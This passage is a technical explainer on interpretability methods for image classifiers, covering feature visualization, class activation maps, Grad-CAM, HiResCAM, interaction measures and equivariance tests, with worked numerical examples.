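For a photograph, the second term is zero, so the output depends on feathers. During a search that starts from noise, the first term is zero, so the image develops into a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer of InceptionV1 lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, a different method added responses that stay at zero for photographs and become active only at the much higher levels that synthesized images reach. This gave all 512 channels of a layer nearly identical visualizations without changing accuracy.

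Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, because ordinary networks do not contain circuits built to deceive. They compared its responses to synthesized class images with its responses to photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 is typical of two photographs from different classes. The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network's layers and increased only in the last third.

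Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. Their result is strong evidence that most of the network processes the images differently from photographs in producing a high class score. Repetition may be part of the reason, since an image full of copies can activate a channel in many places where a photograph of one object does not. A class image might still correctly show a part that matters in the later layers.

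They also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points is generally not enough to predict its other values. Guessing the midpoint between the minimum and maximum response for every image gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extreme images and their values can guarantee a smaller error without much stronger assumptions about the function.

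The ordered and reversed channels are a small example of this. Both reach their maximum sum of 4 for the alternating column, and both have a sum of 0 for an empty one. But for the column W O – W O – W O, the first has a sum of 3 and the second a sum of 1. Because the two channels share the same extreme images, a viewer cannot tell from those images which channel will respond strongly to windows above wheels. Some predictions can still succeed under the theorem, and a varied set of images provides more information than a single maximum.

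Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to suggest explanations, not to confirm them, and combining them with other methods. For example, an image that repeats windows and wheels might suggest that the channel responds only when a window is above a wheel. Measuring its response to one window above one wheel, and then to the same pair reversed, would test this directly, without the extra copies that a channel objective rewards.

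## What heatmaps show about arrangement

An attribution map explains a network's output for one photograph. In many networks, the final step from the heat to the class score does not depend on where the heat lies, so the map may not show how the network used the photograph's layout, even though it seems to.

### A class score as the mean of a map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map, or CAM, for networks that end in global average pooling and a linear classifier. Let f(k, i) be the response of channel k at position i of the last feature maps, N the number of positions, and w(k) the weight that links channel k to a class. As with BagNet heatmaps, weighting the responses first and averaging afterwards gives the same result as the reverse order, so the class score, leaving out the bias, is

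S = (1/N) Σ M(i), with M(i) = Σ w(k) · f(k, i)

M is the class activation map, and the score is its mean. (Zhou and colleagues pool by adding instead of averaging, so their score is the sum of the map.)

Suppose two channels each have 2 by 2 positions. One has a response of 4 in the top left and a weight of 1, and the other has a response of 2 in the bottom right and a weight of −1. All other responses are zero.

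| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Map after reordering the positions | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Rearranging positions within the final feature maps moves the highlighted areas of the heatmap but leaves the score at 0.5. Rearranging the photograph itself can still change the score, because earlier filters may respond to how the parts are arranged.

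To display a map, Zhou and colleagues enlarged it to the size of the photograph. They also used it to locate objects by drawing a box around the largest connected region with values above 20% of the maximum. In a modified InceptionV1, the top-5 error for naming and locating the object was 43.0%, although the network had never trained on boxes. With global max pooling instead of average pooling, the error was 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that a network can raise an average by responding to every distinctive part of an object, whereas one part is enough for a maximum. These results indicate that the heat often falls on the right object, but not that it shows how the object's parts fit together.

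Averaging can also hide a correct prediction at a single position. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) computed every class's score at each position, or cell, of the last feature maps. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify, ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of images correctly, but the correct class had the highest score in at least one cell for 38.9%. The second test is easier, because every cell gives the network another chance to be right, but the result fits the idea that averaging can hide a small object's strong response.

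### Grad-CAM and the averaging of gradients

A class activation map requires a particular ending to the network. To fit VGG-16 to it, researchers had to replace the fully connected layers and train again, which raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement by taking the channel weights from the gradient. The derivative ∂S/∂f(k, i) is the rate at which the score changes when one response increases slightly. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over positions and uses the result as the channel's weight:

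a(k) = (1/N) Σ ∂S/∂f(k, i)

heat(i) = max(0, Σ a(k) · f(k, i))

In a network with average pooling and a linear classifier, the derivative is w(k)/N at every position, so a(k) is also w(k)/N. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map divided by N, with negative values set to zero. Software usually rescales each map to its own maximum, so dividing by N has no visible effect. Losing the negative values matters more. In the 2 by 2 example, the heat becomes 1 in the top left and 0 everywhere else, so a viewer cannot tell that something in the bottom right lowered the score.

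If the network flattens its last feature maps instead of pooling them, the derivative can differ from one position to another, and averaging it hides how the network uses position. Recall the mouth channel whose four positions have the weights −1, 0, 1 and 2 from top to bottom. The average weight is 0.5, so a mouth response of 3 gets the same heat everywhere:

| Position of the mouth | Contribution to the "face" score | Grad-CAM heat |
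|---|---|---|
| Top | −3 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0 | 1.5 |
| Third | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bottom | 6 | 1.5 |

The map shows a mouth at the top as evidence for a face, even though it counts against one. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies each response by the derivative at the same position. Before HiResCAM sets negative values to zero, its values exactly match the contributions in the middle column.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that the problem occurs in a trained network. They built a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps are 14 positions high and permanently set the classifier's weights for the lowest nine rows to zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the restriction. They then tested the network on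 pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unused strip.

Grad-CAM put heat on the animal in the strip that the classifier did not use. On 100 pictures spliced from photographs, the magnitude of the heat in that strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) averaged 23% of the magnitude for the whole map. The figure was between 20% and 52% for six related methods and zero for HiResCAM. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, for a small network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected heat is positive wherever the image has any content, even if the classifier cannot use it.

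HiResCAM made the opposite error. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no influence on the output. The other 82 rows of pixels in the blank area affect the output through responses in the upper rows of the feature maps, so HiResCAM shows their influence higher in the image than the pixels themselves.

### How heat ends up in the wrong place

Enlarging a 7 by 7 map to the size of a photograph assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists this as an assumption that class activation maps need in order to work, although receptive fields in deep networks are usually very large. A convolution with a single weight shows how badly the assumption can fail:

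y[i] = x[i + 3]

For the input 0 0 0 0 5 0 0 0, the layer's response of 5 appears at the second position, three places to the left of the 5 in the input. Although the layer is perfectly equivariant, a heatmap based on it would be wrong by the same distance in every image.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked for cells in trained networks that depend on pixels other than those beneath them. They chose one cell of the last feature maps and changed the photograph in up to 500 small steps, each of which reduced the cell's responses. The pixels that changed most were those that mattered for the cell. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In face recognition, the cells of a shallow network depended mostly on the pixels beneath them, while in deeper networks, cells at the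 top of the map depended on the centre of the face.

The evidence consists of a few pictures, and there may be several ways to silence a cell, of which the search finds only one. Karjauv's measurements cover many more images. He counted the photographs in which at least one background cell, outside every box around the labelled object, had the object's class as its top class. Then he covered the object and counted again:

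| Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

The drops suggest that information from the object had spread to cells over the background. They are largest for Swin and MaxViT, which use attention. In ResNet-50 the share hardly fell, so most of its background predictions probably came from the surroundings, such as water around a boat. Covering an object adds an artificial shape to the picture, so the difference between the columns is only a rough measure of how much information had spread.

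To check whether the heat in a region depends on the pixels beneath it, one can cover the rest of the image and compute the map again. If it does, the heat should stay nearly the same. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes using this principle to train networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples. The edge of the cover can excite some filters, as Zhang and Günther warn about black squares, so it helps to repeat the check with the covered area filled in different ways.

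### Why one number per place cannot describe a relation

Even perfectly placed heat assigns one number to each region, and a relation between two regions belongs to neither of them. Suppose that four networks give a face with eyes above a mouth a score of 6, and a picture without either part a score of 0. They reach the score in different ways:

| Rule for the score | Eyes only | Mouth only | Both | Interaction | Both, swapped |
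|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for each part, anywhere | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 for each part in its usual half of the image | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 if both parts are present, anywhere | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 if the eyes are above the mouth | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The Shapley value is a common way to divide a score among regions. It adds the regions in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. For the last rule, adding the eyes first raises the score by 0 and adding them second raises it by 6, so their value is 3. The mouth's value is also 3. The other three rules give the same values, so all four networks have the same heatmap for this face, although only two of them respond to the swap.

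An interaction measure scores pairs of regions instead. For regions A and B, it compares their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

I(A, B) = S(both) − S(A only) − S(B only) + S(neither)

The interaction separates networks that add up evidence from those that need both parts. Brendel and Bethge's masking test uses the same idea. A negative interaction means the parts are partly redundant. If the score were 6 with either part or both, and 0 with neither, the interaction would be 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6.

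Interaction and dependence on arrangement are different properties. The third rule has an interaction of 6 but does not depend on layout, while the second depends on layout without any interaction, so the swap column is needed to distinguish the two properties. When the parts are swapped, the interaction falls from 6 to 0 under the last rule but stays at 6 under the third. Measuring the interaction in both arrangements therefore shows whether two parts interact only when they are in the right order.

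The measure should use scores, not probabilities. If the first network's only rival class has a fixed score of 6, the softmax turns scores of 0, 3 and 6 into probabilities of 0.002, 0.047 and 0.5. The interaction is then about 0.41, even though the network only adds up parts. The amount of computation is another obstacle. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells, and measuring every pair by covering one or two cells at a time takes 1,226 passes through the network.

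Few attribution methods score interactions. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does, MoXI, which uses Shapley values to find groups of pixels that are important together. But a highlighted group does not show whether its pixels had to be in particular places.

### Testing whether explanations move with the image

If shifting a photograph leaves a network's output exactly the same, a faithful heatmap should shift with the photograph. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this requirement into a score. For an explanation e, an input x and a set G of transformations that do not affect the output, the equivariance score is

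(1/|G|) Σ cos( e(Tx), T e(x) )

where T runs over G, |G| is the number of transformations, and cos is cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the map always moves with the input. Some explanations should not change at all, such as a list of the training examples that influenced an output. For these, an invariance score compares e(Tx) with e(x) itself.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 12 explanation methods on networks with built-in symmetries. Convolutional networks for heartbeat recordings and small pictures of clothing were invariant to wrap-around shifts, and networks for text and for sets of points in space were invariant to the order of their inputs. Any symmetry score below 1 therefore came from the explanation method rather than the network.

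Two heatmap methods, Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, consistently fell short. In one example, the network gave a shifted T-shirt exactly the same probability as before, but the Gradient SHAP map changed. The cause is the baseline, the input that a method uses to represent missing content. Suppose that a network adds up two pixels and that a method measures how much the score drops when the baseline's value replaces each pixel in turn:

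| Baseline | Map for the input 3 0 | Map for the shifted input 0 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 3 0 | 0 3 |
| 1 0 | 2 0 | −1 3 |

With the uniform baseline, the map moves with the input. With the non-uniform baseline, the second map should be 0 2 but is −1 3, because the baseline did not move with the input. Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation have the same problem because they use random baselines. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that a broad family of methods, including Integrated Gradients, is equivariant to shifts and reorderings if the network is invariant to them and they leave the baseline unchanged.

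Explanations that should stay the same always did if they were computed from the network's training loss, but those computed from an internal layer stayed the same only if that layer was invariant.

The guarantees weaken quickly when the network is only nearly invariant, as most classifiers are because of downsampling and borders. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained convolutional networks that flatten their last feature maps, using randomly shifted training examples. The outputs became almost invariant, yet the heatmaps were clearly less equivariant. They found the same in networks designed to tolerate rotations and reflections, where the gradient lost its equivariance during training while the output remained nearly stable. A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

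g(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(100x)

A function can stay within 0.01 of x while its slope varies between 0 and 2. Similarly, a gradient-based heatmap can change greatly between two inputs that give almost the same network output. When an ordinary classifier's heatmap fails to follow a shift in the image, the cause may be a real irregularity in the network or a defect in the heatmap method. A score that measures only whether the heatmap follows the shift cannot distinguish the two.

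A high score does not prove that an explanation is good. A map with the same heat everywhere gets a perfect score, and so does a map that is always three places too far to the left. Crabbé and van der Schaar present the scores as one criterion among several. The test also uses only transformations that leave the network's output unchanged, so it does not cover swapping the eyes and mouth when that changes the output.

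### Newer methods that aim for consistent maps

Recent work mostly concerns vision transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) presents a method that passes the score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer without changing the total. It proves that the resulting maps are equivariant to shifts and tests the method on Swin-T. When the image shifted by whole attention windows, the network's computation changed slightly, but the maps still had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the shifted originals, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The correlation fell as the network's computation changed more, as one would expect if the maps follow the network.

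*DAVE* (2026) instead filters the attribution, keeping only the part that moves consistently under small transformations of the image. One can do something similar for any heatmap by shifting the image slightly, shifting the resulting map back, and averaging over many shifts. This removes noise, but if a one-pixel shift really changes which region a network relies on, the averaged map hides that change too.

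Jiao and colleagues change the network instead of the explanation. Their method selects, one at a time, the image regions that best support the prediction, then trains the network to rely on the corresponding regions after a flip or a rotation. For a vision transformer, the stability of the maps rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. ResNet-50's accuracy on transformed photographs rose by 0.55 points. Training can thus make the evidence somewhat more consistent, but 0.27 is still low, and these results do not measure whether the network relates one region to another.

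### Comparing the change in score with the change in the map

The most direct way to study arrangement with a heatmap is to rearrange the parts of the image and compare the change in the score with the change in the map. In a network with average pooling and a linear classifier, this comparison is exact because the score is the mean of the class activation map.

Suppose that the last layer has three channels: one for windows, one for wheels, and the filter that responds at a window with a wheel directly below it. Their weights for "car" are 1, 1 and 2. In a column of four positions, each detected part or pair gives a response of 1:

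| Column, from top to bottom | Map | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, window, wheel, blank | 0 3 1 0 | 1 |
| Blank, wheel, window, blank | 0 1 1 0 | 0.5 |
| Prediction for the swap if each part keeps its heat | 0 1 3 0 | 1 |

The first map makes the window look three times as important as the wheel. After the swap, the window's heat is 1 instead of the predicted 3. This difference of 2, averaged over four positions, accounts for the entire 0.5 drop in the score. The extra heat in the first map came from the relation between the two parts, which the network happened to record at the window's position.

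Rescaling would spoil this comparison. If software divides each map by its own maximum, the first becomes 0 1 ⅓ 0 and the second 0 1 1 0. The wheel then looks more important in the second map, although its unscaled contribution is 1 in both. The test therefore needs unscaled maps that keep their negative values, and scores from before the softmax.

For a photograph, the same test takes four steps:

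1. Record the score and the map for the original.
2. Cut out the two parts, paste them back where they were, and record both again. This shows the effect of the seams.
3. Swap the parts, and compare the new map with a copy of the map from step 2 in which the heat has moved with the parts.
4. Shift the whole photograph by a few pixels, to find out how much the score and the map vary when the arrangement stays the same.

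A change counts only if it is clearly larger than the variation in step 4. The possible outcomes are:

| Score after the swap | Heat after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Moves with the parts | This swap does not matter to the score |
| Lower | Moves with the parts but weakens | The score depends on the relation between the parts, or on where each lies in the image |
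| Lower | Stays in the old places | The heat came from the surroundings, or the map misplaces it |
| About the same | Changes in other ways | Gains and losses cancel out, or the map is unstable |

If rearranging the eyes and mouth lowers the score and weakens the heat, the network may depend on where the parts are relative to each other or on where each one is in the image. Putting the eyes back above the mouth and moving the pair to a new place can distinguish between these explanations. If the score recovers wherever the pair is placed, the network depends on the parts' relative positions. If it stays low, each part's position in the image matters.
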